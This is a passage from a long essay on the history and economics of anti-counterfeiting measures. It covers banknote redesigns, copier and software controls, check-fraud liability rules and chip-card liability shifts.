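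The same properties help explain why the first polymer note took almost twenty years to reach the public. A new paper design can use existing mills, inks and presses, but a plastic note needs a film that survives years of folding, new inks, and machines that can print, sort and count it. There was probably less urgency too, since the forgers were in prison and the paper notes were still usable. Australia kept using paper money in the meantime, so the polymer note's real test came from the next generation of forgers.

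Polymer made counterfeiting harder but did not end it. In 2013 Britain, which still printed its notes on paper, had about fourteen times Australia's rate of counterfeiting. But in 2006 American, Australian and Colombian investigators raided an operation in Colombia that was printing counterfeit Australian notes on polymer. It had enough material to make fakes with a face value of up to A$5 million.

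### The round pound

For about two decades, 2 to 3 percent of Britain's round £1 coins were counterfeit, a far higher rate than for the Australian notes. The profit on each fake was small, so counterfeiters had to make and distribute many of them. The coin's low value also protected counterfeiters, because few people would examine a coin closely to avoid losing £1.

Arrests can end a wave of forgery that has a single source. Between 1994 and 1998, a gang led by Stephen Jory printed about £50 million in fake £20 notes in a garage in Essex. These made up two-thirds of Britain's counterfeit money at the time, and some were good enough for banks to hand out again. The police caught Jory and his associates, but no arrest stopped the forgery of pound coins, and detections stayed high year after year.

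The government announced a new twelve-sided pound coin with new security features in March 2014 and issued it in March 2017. The round pound ceased to be legal tender that October, so the changeover took only seven months. In 1940, by contrast, the Bank of England kept reissuing its old small notes until it had enough threaded ones to replace them, so forgers could still copy the easier version. Withdrawing the round pound also dealt with the old fakes, since a shop that refused every round coin did not need to tell real ones from forgeries.

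### A forgery that better notes would not have stopped

In the Portuguese fraud of 1925, a genuine printer filled a forged order, so none of the features described so far would have helped. An associate of the swindler Arthur Alves Reis collected the notes in suitcases from the London printer, Waterlow & Sons, and took them to Portugal by train. Reis persuaded the printer that the central bank had approved these odd arrangements. Portugal's reputation for corruption and the printer's wish for new business helped him. If Waterlow had confirmed the contract with the Bank of Portugal through a channel that Reis did not control, the fraud would probably have failed at the first letter.

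He used the money to found a commercial bank, invest in Angolan mines and buy shares in the Bank of Portugal, which was privately owned. If he had gained control of the Bank of Portugal, he could have approved his own print run retroactively. He was exposed because his bank's easy success aroused envy and suspicion. The scandal contributed to the fall of the government and the rise of the Salazar dictatorship.

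## Currency changed on a forecast: the color copier

Australia's central bank sought a better note when forged $10 notes were already in circulation, but American officials began preparing for the color copier while it was rare and had produced almost no counterfeits. GAO's *Counterfeit U.S. Currency Abroad* (1996), a study by the office that investigates federal agencies for Congress, dates their coordinating committee to 1982. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Secret Service and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing still run the committee. A series of studies beginning in 1983 all concluded that copiers and printers were becoming good enough and cheap enough to threaten the dollar.

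### From warning to thread, 1982–1991

In 1985 a National Research Council committee expected high-quality color copiers and scanners to spread over the next five years, and it wanted protection against this threat in place by the end of the decade.

The committee worried more about office workers than about professional counterfeiters. Professionals used offset printing, which requires skill, plates and a press, so they had to print many notes to recover their investment. A large print run usually gave the Secret Service enough leads to find the press. In 1991 agents seized $87 million in counterfeits before they entered circulation, about five dollars for every one that got through. In one National Research Council scenario, an office worker who suddenly needs a few hundred dollars copies some bills at the end of the day and tries one in a change machine. Someone who does this now and then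 leaves no pattern for the police to follow. The copier therefore weakened both of the dollar's protections, the difficulty of printing and police work.

The 1985 committee recommended a security thread, a watermark in one part of the note, and shading built from a varying pattern of dots. In its first round of changes, the government adopted only the thread from this list and added microprinting. It did not add a watermark until 1996, probably because the thread and the tiny letters fitted onto the 1929 design without visibly changing it, whereas a watermark needs an area of blank paper. The committee had foreseen this difficulty and warned the government in 1985, and again in 1987, not to rule out large departures from the traditional design in advance.

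GAO dates the change to 1990, the series date printed on the notes, but the public first received them in 1991. The Treasury must have decided on the change between the 1985 recommendation and 1990, so the first notes were issued at most six years after the decision. They came out about a year after the committee's deadline.

### How the features defeat a copier

A copier shines a lamp on the surface of a note and records the light reflected at one angle. It does not capture features that show only when light passes through the paper, features that change when the note tilts, or detail finer than its own dots.

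The thread lies inside the paper, so it appears as a dark line when someone holds the note up to a window and is hard to see otherwise. A copy either lacks the line or has it printed on the surface, where it is always visible. A watermark also shows against the light, because the papermaker varies the thickness of the sheet and the thinner parts let more light through. In 1987 the committee ranked threads, watermarks and other changes to the body of the paper as the most effective protections, because a flat copy cannot reproduce them. They also help against a method used by forgers in Colombia, who bleached genuine low-value notes and printed higher values on the paper. A bleached note keeps its original thread, such as one marked with the $5 denomination.

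Whether microprinting deters copying depends on the copier's resolution. If the letters are a fifth of a millimeter high, a machine that prints 300 dots per inch makes each one two or three dots tall, but a readable capital needs about five. At 600 dots per inch the letter is nearly five dots tall, and at 1,200 it is more than nine. By 1993 office machines were moving to 600, and the National Research Council's committee expected 1,200 to follow, so it called microprinting only a temporary deterrent.

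The 1996 notes also had fine parallel lines behind the portrait, which can produce bands in a scanned copy because a scanner samples at regular intervals. A scanner that takes 300 samples per inch takes about 11.8 per millimeter. If the note has 11 lines per millimeter, the samples drift in and out of step with the lines about 0.8 times per millimeter. The copy then shows bands about 1.2 millimeters apart where the original looks evenly gray. The dot shading proposed in 1985 works similarly. Neither works once the scanner is fine enough to pick up each line or dot.

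Color-shifting ink, also added in 1996, contains tiny layered flakes that reflect different colors at different angles. The number in the lower right corner of the new $100 note changes from green to black when the note is tilted, while on a copy it stays one color. The committee thought such inks would stop casual counterfeiters if people were willing to tilt the note and check, but it had little evidence that Americans were willing to do so.

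### The redesign of 1996

According to GAO, the Treasury's inspector general reported in June 1995 that the features added to notes in 1990 had been less effective than hoped, partly because the government had no adequate long-term program to tell the public about them. Foreign police told GAO that counterfeiters in Paris had avoided the new features by copying 1988 notes, which were still valid.

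By then the government was well into a larger redesign. After 1990 its coordinating committee set up a task force to work on it, and in 1992 the task force commissioned the National Research Council to recommend features that the public could check. The study came out in December 1993. According to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, its recommendations included color-shifting ink, a watermark, microprinting and a thread. The first new note, the $100, followed in March 1996, with a portrait that was 50 percent larger and moved off center. It came about four years after the task force commissioned the study, although the Federal Reserve says it takes almost a year to make a single production plate.

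The Bureau estimated that the new features would add $7.5 million to $10 million to the cost of producing the $100 note in the first year. In 1992, copiers and printers had produced only $6 million to $8 million in counterfeits across all denominations. At that level, preventing the public's losses would not have covered the cost of a redesign, so the case for it depended on the forecast that this counterfeiting would grow.

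The government also had its own income to protect. About 60 percent of American currency was abroad, and a Treasury official told GAO that a 1 percent drop in those holdings would cost the Treasury $75 million a year. By that estimate, the new features would pay for themselves if they prevented a drop of just over 0.1 percent. This probably explains why the Treasury took counterfeiting more seriously than the losses from counterfeits alone would warrant.

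Concern for foreign holders was also a reason not to recall the old notes. Several foreign officials recommended a recall because forgers could otherwise keep copying the old design. The Treasury thought a recall would be enormously expensive and might shake confidence in the dollar, which had never been recalled. The Federal Reserve planned to replace old $50 and $100 notes as they passed through its banks. A $100 note lasted six years or more, so the old design would remain common for a long time. Officials expected merchants to come to prefer the new notes and to look harder at the old ones. Britain could withdraw its round pound within months, but far fewer people abroad kept their savings in it.

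### The forecast against the counts

The forecast about machines was accurate. Two companies sold color copiers in 1985, and 21 made color copiers or printers by 1992. About 30,000 color copiers were then in use in the United States, and one model cost $13,500, about a third of the 1985 price. The earlier committees had also predicted that computer printers would become a bigger threat than copiers because they were cheaper, and the 1993 figures supported this.

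Before October 1992 the Secret Service had seen only a few counterfeits from ink-jet machines. In the next nine months it recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases, involving roughly 2,300 notes worth about $66,000. Over half of the cases involved $20 notes, and in more than a third of those the forger had passed only one or two. The committee had predicted this kind of scattered, small-scale forgery in 1985.

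Copier-made counterfeits started from a very low base but grew fast, totaling $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. The 1991 figure was about 2 percent of all counterfeits passed or seized in the country that year. The 1993 committee pointed out that if the amount kept doubling every year, it would reach $1.6 billion to $2 billion in 2000. The arithmetic is right, but four years of data cannot support a forecast of eight more years of doubling. The committee offered the figure as an illustration and expected the government to act long before 2000.

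The Secret Service counted roughly $40 million in counterfeits of every kind passed in the United States in 2000. The doubling had therefore stopped, but it is hard to say how much the new notes contributed. The government introduced them partway through the forecast period, and the doubling might well have stopped without them.

The prediction about methods was more accurate. When the Treasury introduced its next $20 note in 2003, it said that digital equipment had produced less than 1 percent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and nearly 40 percent in 2002. (The 1995 figure presumably leaves out ordinary office copiers, since copiers and printers together had already accounted for several percent in 1992.) Total counterfeiting grew much more slowly than digital counterfeiting, so digital forgery seems mostly to have replaced offset printing. As the committee had feared,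 police also lost much of their advantage and came to seize only a small share of counterfeit money before it circulated.

The threat was therefore real, but it took closer to fifteen years than five to become a large part of the problem. An issuer waiting for proof in 1985 could have waited another seven years and still issued a new note before digital forgery became common. The 1991 thread came well before that, but it had little visible effect because the public had not been taught about it, so the value of introducing it early is doubtful.

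### Did Superdollars cause the redesign?

A different explanation, popular at the time, was that the Treasury issued the 1996 notes in response to the Superdollar, an extremely good counterfeit $100 note that the Secret Service first detected in fiscal year 1990. A task force of House Republicans reported in 1992 and 1994 that a Middle Eastern government was printing the counterfeits on state-owned presses, and that between $100 million and several billion dollars' worth were in circulation. If that explanation is right, the redesign was a late response to a major forgery.

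The dates suggest that the Superdollar did not prompt the thread. The coordinating committee, the first studies and the 1985 recommendation all came before anyone had seen one. The Treasury's account suggests the same about the 1996 notes. Its officials described the redesign to GAO as "a preemptive step" against high-tech counterfeiting. In *Counterfeit U.S. Currency Abroad*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee, JayEtta Hecker (1996), who led GAO's study, said that Treasury officials were most concerned about the rapid advance in photographic and printing devices. The Treasury and the Secret Service also said that Superdollars were a small portion of the counterfeits detected.

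That last point is weaker than it sounds, because agencies can count only the notes they find. GAO met many foreign police officers and bankers who had incomplete information on how to recognize a Superdollar, so some banks may have been putting the counterfeits back into circulation. The Treasury also had an interest in playing down a story that might alarm holders of dollars. But the task force produced no public evidence for its claim of billions. In 2006 the Secret Service told Congress that it had seized about $50 million of the notes over sixteen years. By then the American government was blaming North Korea.

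A watermark and color-shifting ink are better suited to stopping someone with an office machine, so these features don't suggest a plan to defeat a hostile state. The 1993 committee assumed that forgers with a government's resources could eventually reproduce any visible feature, and the makers of the Superdollar did go on to copy the 1996 design. Against such forgers the government relied on hidden features that Federal Reserve machines can read, on investigators and on diplomacy.

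Foreign counterfeiting in general had a stronger influence than the Superdollar did. Since 1991 more than half of the counterfeits found in circulation in the United States, by value, had come from abroad, and in fiscal 1994 the share was about two-thirds. Most were the work of professionals. One Canadian operation accounted for over $10 million in $100 notes. Ink-jet counterfeiters copied the $20 note most often, so officials concerned only with office machines would probably have started there. They started with the $100 because it was the note most widely counterfeited abroad, and the new $20 came two years later. The forecast about copiers seems to have prompted the redesign, and existing forgery abroad helped determine which note came first.

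Unreliable figures on foreign forgery alarmed Congress. Detections abroad rose from $30 million in fiscal 1992 to $121 million in 1993, and the Secret Service cited this as a 300 percent increase in counterfeiting. GAO pointed out that the Secret Service had begun that year to look for cases instead of waiting for reports. A few large seizures could also swing the total, as in 1989, when it jumped from $14 million to $88 million and then fell back. Nearly half of the detections abroad in 1994 came from the six countries where the Secret Service had permanent offices.

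### The euro: protection before the first note

The European Union prepared for counterfeiting before euro notes came out on January 1, 2002, when forgers had no experience with them. The danger was easy to foresee because people in twelve countries would start handling unfamiliar notes on the same day, much as many British people had to learn about paper money in 1797. The fixed date also gave governments a deadline, which the American committee of 1985 never had.

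In May 2000 the member states agreed to set the maximum sentence for counterfeiting money at eight years' imprisonment or more. Regulation 1338/2001, adopted in June 2001, obliges banks and currency exchange businesses to withdraw any euro note they have good reason to think is false and hand it to the authorities, and it requires penalties for those that don't. Each country has a center that analyzes suspect notes, and the European Central Bank keeps the technical data in a shared database. Europol, the Union's police agency, receives information on the cases. A companion regulation extended most of these duties to member states that kept their own currencies, so that forgers could not avoid them by working there.

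This arrangement addresses the weakness that GAO found in the American figures. Abroad, the Secret Service depended on the cooperation of foreign police and a handful of its own agents, whereas European banks must by law report counterfeits. The euro counts still miss fakes that no one has noticed, but they depend much less on where investigators are.

The European Central Bank recorded about 167,000 counterfeit notes in 2002 and about 550,000 in 2003. The 2002 figure was probably low because forgers needed time to learn the new notes. The 2024 count was similar to that of 2003, at about 554,000, but by then there were more than three times as many genuine notes. The rate was therefore 18 counterfeits per million genuine notes, down from 46 in 2013. A second series of notes with stronger features, which began in 2013, accounts for some of the decline, but its effect cannot be separated from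 that of the rules.

### Controls inside copiers and software

A copier that won't copy money doesn't depend on the public, which appealed to issuers who doubted that people would look closely at their banknotes. Some copiers could already recognize banknotes in 1993, but the National Research Council's committee was unimpressed because the machines stored a limited number of designs, many models lacked the feature, and anyone good with electronics could probably get around it.

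A copier that detects a mark common to many currencies does not need to store every note's design. In early 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that a color copier would not copy a euro note, and he traced this to a pattern of five small circles. He called the pattern EURion, after the euro and the constellation Orion. It appears on the notes of many countries. On the American $20 of 2003, the zeros of small yellow 20s form the circles.

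Image software came next. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group had developed a program that detects protected notes and stops a computer from opening or printing the image. Adobe included it in Photoshop in 2003 and confirmed this in January 2004, after customers complained that the software would not open pictures of money. The central banks announced their system that March. Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, found that Photoshop recognized notes even without the circles, so it must detect some other feature, which the central banks have not disclosed.

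The central banks describe the manufacturers' participation as voluntary. Manufacturers had reasons to cooperate: the central banks supplied the program, few customers had a legitimate need to copy money, and a company whose machine became popular with counterfeiters would have faced bad publicity and perhaps a legal mandate. The burden fell mainly on users, who had no say. American law, for example, allows color pictures of banknotes if they are one-sided and clearly larger or smaller than real notes, but the software blocks an image regardless of how it will be used. Many customers also objected to a major product containing secret code written for central banks, and feared that other material might be blocked next. The banks replied that the system cannot track what people do with their computers.

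Keeping the detection method secret makes it harder for forgers to avoid, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring the control's benefit. The available figures are not encouraging, since the digital share of American counterfeits kept rising after 2003 and passed half within a few years. People could still use older programs, or newer ones without the control. But nobody counts the people who try to scan a $20 note, see a warning and give up. They are the casual counterfeiters the committee feared in 1985, and a control that stops only them could still be worth having.

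Tracking dots don't prevent copying, but they help investigators find the machine that made a copy. In 1993 the committee judged it feasible to fit every color copier and printer with a cheap circuit that would hide the machine's serial number on each page. Some manufacturers were probably already doing so. A Xerox researcher told PC World in 2004 that the company had developed its version about twenty years earlier, to calm fears that counterfeiters would use its color copiers. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one Xerox model. It was a grid of tiny yellow dots, almost invisible to the eye, that encoded the serial number and the date and time of printing.

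The dots raise a more serious privacy objection than the copying controls, because they appear on every color page the machine prints, including political leaflets and leaked documents. In 2017 readers found them on a classified report published by an American news site, and could tell from them when it was printed. The government had already identified the source, Reality Winner, from records of who had printed the file, but the case showed that the dots could also expose people who had never copied a banknote.

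There is little public evidence on how many counterfeiters the dots have helped to catch. Their design also lost much of the deterrent effect the committee had in mind, because for years hardly anyone outside the industry and the police knew that a copy could be traced to the person who made it. The dots are also generally a feature of color laser machines, not of the ink-jet printers that the committee had correctly expected casual counterfeiters to use.

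### The next American redesign

In 1996 officials told GAO that redesign would become a continuing process, because no feature stays secure forever. The intervals between redesigns have since become much longer. Coin World's *OIG report on BEP includes update on redesign schedule* gives the dates of the two rounds so far and the plan for the next.

| Note | First redesign | Second redesign | Planned |
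|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2000 | 2008 | 2032–2035 |
| $10 | 2000 | 2006 | 2026 |
| $20 | 1998 | 2003 | 2030 |
| $50 | 1997 | 2004 | 2028 |
| $100 | 1996 | 2013 | 2034–2038 |

According to Coin World, the planned dates are when each note should be ready for production, so the public may receive it later. The Federal Reserve's *Redesign of FRNs* says that an interagency committee chose the order based on the threat to each denomination and that the Treasury secretary makes the final decision on designs.

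The $10 note comes first in the new series. In March 2026 the Treasury Department's *Defendant's Status Report* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over blind people's access to currency, said the note was on schedule for production that year. Under a 2008 court order, it will have a raised feature that blind people can feel. *BEP's Long Term Transformation* (Mitchell), a trade press account of a June conference, reported that the new series will keep the traditional paper, engraved printing and watermarks, and add security features that have taken more than a decade to develop. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a plan to put the abolitionist Harriet Tubman on the $20 was not moving forward (Zimmermann 2026, *Bessent says plan to put Harriet Tubman on $20 bill not moving forward*).

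The government issued the new $100 four years after commissioning the 1993 study. The present series has been in preparation since 2011. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing attributes the long schedule to developing exclusive features and then testing them in notes for years, and to the more than 10 million machines worldwide that have to accept each new design. If the plan holds, the $20 will go 27 years without a redesign, compared with five years between its 1998 and 2003 redesigns.

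## Checks: who bears the loss and who pays for protection

When a bank detects a forged banknote, whoever holds the note bears the loss, but the issuer chooses the security features. With checks, the law divides the loss among the account holder and the banks that handled the check, and these same parties decide how to protect checks. This division determines s in the break-even formula, the share of the avoided loss that an institution would otherwise bear, so it affects who buys protection and what kind.

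### How a check gets paid

A check is a written order to a bank to pay someone from the writer's account. The recipient usually deposits it at another bank (the bank of deposit), which sends it to the writer's bank (the paying bank). The paying bank deducts the money from the writer's account and pays the bank of deposit. The paying bank generally has until midnight of the next business day to refuse the check. Federal rules require the bank of deposit to let most customers withdraw the money within a few days, so a thief can take it and disappear before the account holder opens a statement.

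Most check fraud takes one of three forms. A thief who steals a blank check can forge the account holder's signature. A thief who steals a completed check can alter the payee or the amount, often by "washing" off the ink with a solvent while leaving the genuine signature intact. A forger can also print a counterfeit check with a real account number. The law treats a counterfeit like a check with a forged signature, because the account holder signed neither.

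Counterfeiting a check takes little equipment. *Contracting Around Finality* (Grengs and Adams, 2004) quotes the swindler Frank Abagnale's account of forging a Pan Am expense check with a blank check from a stationery store, a rented typewriter, a decal from a model airplane kit and some press-on magnetic numerals. He made it out for $568.70. Abagnale's autobiography is unreliable, but the method is plausible.

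### The liability rules

The American rule on forged signatures comes from an English case, Price v. Neal. A man named Lee forged two bills of exchange (written orders to pay, of which the check is one type) in the name of Benjamin Sutton, each directing John Price to pay £40. Edward Neal bought both bills in good faith, and Price paid him. Price later discovered the forgeries and, after Lee had been hanged, sued Neal for the money. In 1762 the judge, Lord Mansfield, ruled that Neal could keep it. He reasoned that if anyone had been careless, it was Price, who had raised no objection when he paid. Even if nobody had been careless, Mansfield saw no reason to move the loss from one innocent man to another.

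The rule survives in the Uniform Commercial Code, including Iowa's version, *Payment or acceptance by mistake* (Iowa Legislature, 2026). A paying bank that mistakes a forged signature for a genuine one cannot recover the money from anyone who accepted the check in good faith and gave value for it, regardless of how good the forgery was.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 4-208* sets the opposite rule for altered checks. Each bank that passes a check along guarantees to the paying bank that nobody has altered it, but guarantees only that it knows of no forgery of the account holder's signature. The loss from an altered check therefore moves back to the bank of deposit, while the paying bank bears the loss from a forged signature or a counterfeit.

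This division made sense when bank employees handled every check. The paying bank had a sample of its customer's signature but could not know whom the customer meant to pay. The bank of deposit saw the check itself and the person who brought it in. Grengs and Adams thought the rule on forged signatures too rigid and proposed in 2004 to keep it only as a default, so that banks could agree to put the loss on whichever party was most willing to bear it.

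A careless customer can lose the benefit of these rules. Under section 3-406 of Nebraska's code, people whose carelessness substantially contributes to a forgery or an alteration cannot recover the loss from a bank that paid in good faith. If the bank was careless too, they share the loss according to fault. The idea goes back at least to Young v. Grote, an 1827 English case in which a customer bore the loss because the person who filled in his check had left room to change £50 to £350. In Critten v. Chemical National Bank (1902), New York's highest court added that customers must compare their returned checks with their own records, a forerunner of the modern duty to read statements and report forgeries.

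The code gives customers at most a year to report, but a deposit agreement can shorten the deadline to as little as 30 days (LexisNexis, 2018). The code lets banks and customers change most of its rules by agreement, although a bank can't disclaim responsibility for bad faith or carelessness (NCLC, *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking*, 2019).

Whether a bank was careless depends on what other banks do. Under the definition that NCLC reprints, a bank that processes checks by machine need not look at each one, as long as it follows its own procedures and these don't differ unreasonably from general banking practice. If most banks stop comparing signatures on small checks, a bank that also stops is not careless. A customer may still try to prove that the procedures were unreasonable, but showing that nobody looked at the check isn't enough.

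### Who loses on a $5,000 check

Suppose a homeowner mails a $5,000 check to a roofer. A thief steals it from the mailbox, washes off the roofer's name, writes in another and deposits the check by phone in an account opened with a false identity. The paying bank deducts $5,000 from the homeowner's account, and the thief withdraws the money.

The homeowner notices the wrong name on the next statement and reports it. Under section 4-401, a bank may charge a customer only for payments the customer authorized, so the paying bank must refund the $5,000. It then claims $5,000 from the bank of deposit, which guaranteed that nobody had altered the check. The bank of deposit can pursue the thief, but thieves are hard to find and seldom have the money, so it normally bears the loss. The homeowner still owes the roofer, who never received the check, and may have to find another $5,000 before the refund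 arrives.

Small changes to the story move the loss to someone else.

| Change to the story | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Bank of deposit, $5,000 |
| The thief prints a counterfeit copy instead of altering the original | Paying bank, $5,000 |
| The roofer raises a $500 check to $5,000 | Bank of deposit, $4,500 |
| The homeowner reports the fraud after 13 months | Homeowner, $5,000 |
| The homeowner's carelessness made the alteration possible | Homeowner, $5,000 |
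| The same, but a court assigns 40 percent of the fault to a careless bank | Homeowner, $3,000; bank, $2,000 |

If the roofer raises the amount of the check, the homeowner pays only the original $500, because section 3-407 keeps an altered check enforceable on its original terms. If the homeowner reports the change after 13 months, a paying bank that refunds the homeowner can't recover the money from the bank of deposit, because the one-year limit also ends the paying bank's claim on the guarantee.

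Images of an altered check and a counterfeit can look identical, so it may be impossible to prove afterward which one a bank received. In 2006 two federal appeals courts decided such disputes. In both cases the paying bank was Wachovia, which had destroyed the original checks and kept images. One court assumed that the thief had altered a genuine check, which put the loss on the bank where it was deposited. The other ruled against Wachovia because it hadn't proved alteration. Since January 2019, a Federal Reserve regulation has required courts to presume alteration when the original is unavailable, unless someone proves otherwise.

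That gave banks a clear answer, but it puts more of the losses on the bank of deposit, which knows least about what the check originally looked like. The homeowner knows the correct payee and could tell the paying bank. But the paying bank bears almost none of the loss on altered checks, so it has little financial reason to ask.

### What set off each protection

People were guarding checks against alteration well before 1900. The Early Office Museum's *Antique Check Protector Gallery* dates the earliest known patent for a mechanical check protector to 1869. The device punched holes in specially printed checks. The gallery also describes an 1837 check printed with a row of amounts. The writer cut off the amounts above the check's value, leaving only the lowest of them as an upper limit. Thomae's 1870 patent, *Improvement in paper for checks, drafts, notes*, covers a paper with a "fugitive"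 tint. Chemicals that remove the ink also remove the tint, so washing leaves a visible patch. The Nutley Historical Society's *George La Monte & Son* credits La Monte's National Safety Paper, made for the same purpose, with helping Americans come to trust checks.

The most famous alteration scheme of the period began in December 1895. A man calling himself A. H. Dean rented an office in San Francisco and opened a bank account with $2,500, according to a trade press account reprinted in *Case of De Frees Critten v The Chemical National Bank*. Two weeks later he deposited a draft that his associate, Charles Becker, had raised from $12 to $22,000. In 1911 Scientific American wrote that banks could hardly protect themselves if all forgers had Becker's skill, as quoted in *Unlocking History* (2019), an article from California's prison department.

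Becker's forgery helped the makers of check-writing machines, but it didn't start their business. The best-known machine, the Protectograph, printed a line such as "NOT OVER TWO THOUSAND $2000" across the check. Its manufacturer claimed in 1913 advertisements, quoted by the Early Office Museum, that at least 90 percent of commercial banks used it and that nearly 250,000 machines were in service. These figures are probably inflated. A machine gave a business some protection against forgers and against a charge of carelessness, so the liability rules may have helped sales. Steady losses and manufacturers' warnings about forgery seem to have been what prompted buyers. The machines protected the amount but not the payee, and professional forgers learned to get around similar devices. A handbook on forgery available from Project Gutenberg lists patching perforated paper among their methods.

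Banks adopted the magnetic-ink numbers along the bottom of a check so that machines could sort checks by bank and account, not to prevent forgery. Parkwood Estate's *Curious Curator Protectograph Cheque Writer* dates the standard to 1959. Sorting machines reject numbers printed in ordinary ink, which catches crude counterfeits. But the machines also ended clerks' routine examination of checks, and forgers could soon buy magnetic numerals and, later, magnetic toner for laser printers. The numbers probably did not make checks safer overall.

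American banks began selling positive pay to companies around 1990 in response to counterfeiting, which desktop computers and laser printers had made easy. The company sends its bank a list of the checks it has issued, with their numbers and amounts. When a check arrives for payment, the bank compares it with the list and asks the company about any mismatch. This catches counterfeits with invented numbers and checks with raised amounts. The basic service doesn't compare names, however, so the bank may still pay a check if a thief has washed off the payee's name and replaced it without changing the amount, unless the company also buys payee matching.

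Paying banks bear the loss on counterfeit checks, so they had a strong incentive to promote positive pay. Some also made customers who declined it responsible for the frauds it would have stopped. In 2010 a federal court in Minnesota upheld such a clause. A thief had changed the payee on a food company's check for about $154,000. Because the company had turned down positive pay, its insurer could not recover the money from the bank. Banks sell the service mainly to businesses, and few households have it.

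Congress passed the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, known as Check 21, in 2003 because the planes that carried checks between cities had stopped flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. At the peak of the disruption, the Federal Reserve had credited banks with some $47 billion for checks it had not yet collected, compared with a few hundred million dollars on a normal day. It was already working on a plan to let banks exchange images of checks. From October 2004, a printed copy of a check's image, called a "substitute check," had the same legal standing as the original. By about 2010, banks were exchanging nearly all checks electronically.

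Companies had paid for watermarks, chemically reactive paper and heat-sensitive ink, but these features cannot be tested on an image of a check. They now protect only when someone, such as a teller, examines the original. Under Check 21, a bank that turns a check into a substitute must compensate another bank for losses caused by having only the copy, for instance where the paying bank would have looked for a watermark. This rule assigns the loss but does not make the fraud harder to commit. When customers deposit checks by phone, a practice that spread after 2009, no teller sees the original either.

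### The surge since 2020

Check fraud cost banks $475 million to $875 million in 1995, according to a Federal Reserve estimate cited by Grengs and Adams. It grew quickly during the pandemic as thieves turned to the mail, which carried many relief payments in 2020 and 2021. FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, says in *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* that postal inspectors received 299,020 complaints of mail theft between March 2020 and February 2021, 161 percent more than in the previous twelve months. Robbers attacked 412 mail carriers in the year to October 2022.

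Banks filed more than 350,000 reports of possible check fraud in 2021, 23 percent more than in 2020 according to FinCEN, and over 680,000 in 2022. These reports count suspected fraud rather than losses, and some of the growth may reflect more careful reporting. Fox News reported in *Scammers are stealing checks from the mail. Here's how to protect yours* (2026) that check fraud doubled from 2021 to 2023. Reports had already almost doubled by 2022, so the steepest growth was probably over by then.

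In February 2023 FinCEN asked banks to mark reports that involved stolen mail. Over the next six months it received 15,417, covering $688 million in transactions, a total that includes failed attempts and some double counting. The median report was for $14,215, far more than a typical household check. From a manual review, FinCEN estimated that thieves had altered the checks in about 44 percent of the reports, used them to make counterfeits in 26 percent and fraudulently signed them in 20 percent. Thieves preferred to deposit checks by phone or at cash machines, where no employee would see them. Liability for altered checks, the largest category, falls on the bank of deposit. This rule was once justified by that bank's chance to inspect the check, but the thieves had found a way to avoid inspection.

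*Still sending checks in the mail* (de Visé, 2026) reports that Americans lost more to check fraud in 2025 than to debit card or gift card scams. One reason may be that people now write fewer but larger checks. In August 2026, prosecutors charged mail carriers over stolen checks, the largest of which was for just over $1.5 million, according to *Postal carriers charged in $24M Houston check theft* (Pape, 2026). *Thief Steals Thousands From Elderly SF Woman* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that by early September the Postal Service was urging customers to reconsider mailing checks and warning that thieves were also targeting its blue collection boxes.

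### Moving away from paper

The main federal response so far has been to use fewer checks. In March 2025 an executive order directed the Treasury to stop issuing paper checks by the end of September, as far as the law allowed. The order cited fraud as one reason and said Treasury checks were 16 times more likely than electronic payments to be lost, stolen, altered or returned as undeliverable. In June the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators asked the public for ideas on reducing payments fraud, with questions on data sharing, education and possible changes to the rules on check fraud, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Deadline request for information on addressing payments fraud* (2025).

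The Federal Reserve then asked in December whether it should go on processing checks. CU Times' *Federal Reserve seeks input on future of its check processing services* (2025) describes choices ranging from heavy investment in new equipment to winding the service down. Americans wrote more than 40 billion checks in 2000 and about 11 billion in 2021. In a memo quoted by Payments Dive, staff warned that the equipment was aging and would soon need substantial investment. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, voted against the request because she thought it favored ending the service. In her dissent, Bowman (2025) noted that checks made up about 5 percent of noncash payments in 2021 but 21 percent of their value.

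Eliminating checks would eliminate check fraud, but thieves may move to other payments. PYMNTS's *Fed Signals Shift as Washington Targets Paper Checks* cites a survey in which 63 percent of organizations had experienced check fraud in 2024 and only 2 percent had experienced fraud on real-time payments. The gap is presumably due in part to many organizations not using real-time payments. The survey's co-sponsor, The Clearing House, also runs one of the two networks that carry them. If institutions spend less on protecting checks because volume is declining, the remaining checks could be less protected just as the average check gets larger.

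### Chip cards: a liability rule with a date

Payment card networks deliberately used liability to make others buy protection. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so anyone who copies the data can make a working duplicate. A chip computes a new code for each purchase, using a secret key and details such as the amount and a random number from the terminal. The issuing bank checks the code, and a thief who copies it can't use it again.

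A chip on a payment card protects against counterfeiting only if the shop's terminal can read it, so banks and retailers each had a reason to wait for the other. Retailers gained little from new terminals because the issuing bank usually bore the loss when someone paid in a shop with a counterfeit card. Under a liability shift, the side that hasn't adopted the chip bears the loss. If a shop swipes the stripe of a chip card and the card is counterfeit, the shop bears the loss. The bank still bears it if it issued the card without a chip.

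In Britain the liability shift took effect on January 1, 2005. The networks had announced the date by May 2003, when shoppers in Northampton began trying out chip cards with a PIN. By the banking industry's figures, card fraud in British shops fell from £218.8 million in 2004 to £72.1 million in 2006. But the cards still had magnetic stripes, and criminals copied them for use in countries without chip terminals. Losses from counterfeit cards rose from £129.7 million in 2004 to £169.8 million in 2008, and fraud by phone, mail and internet rose from £150.8 million to £328.4 million. Total card fraud was higher in 2008 than before the shift, but by 2010 it had fallen below the 2004 level, after banks improved their fraud detection and more countries adopted chips.

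Visa announced the American liability shift in August 2011, to take effect on October 1, 2015, and the other large networks adopted the same date. Thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in November and December 2013, more than two years after the announcement. The breach therefore can't have triggered the plan, but it sped up adoption. Target spent $100 million to put chip terminals in its stores about a year ahead of the deadline, and in October 2014 President Obama ordered chips for government payment cards.

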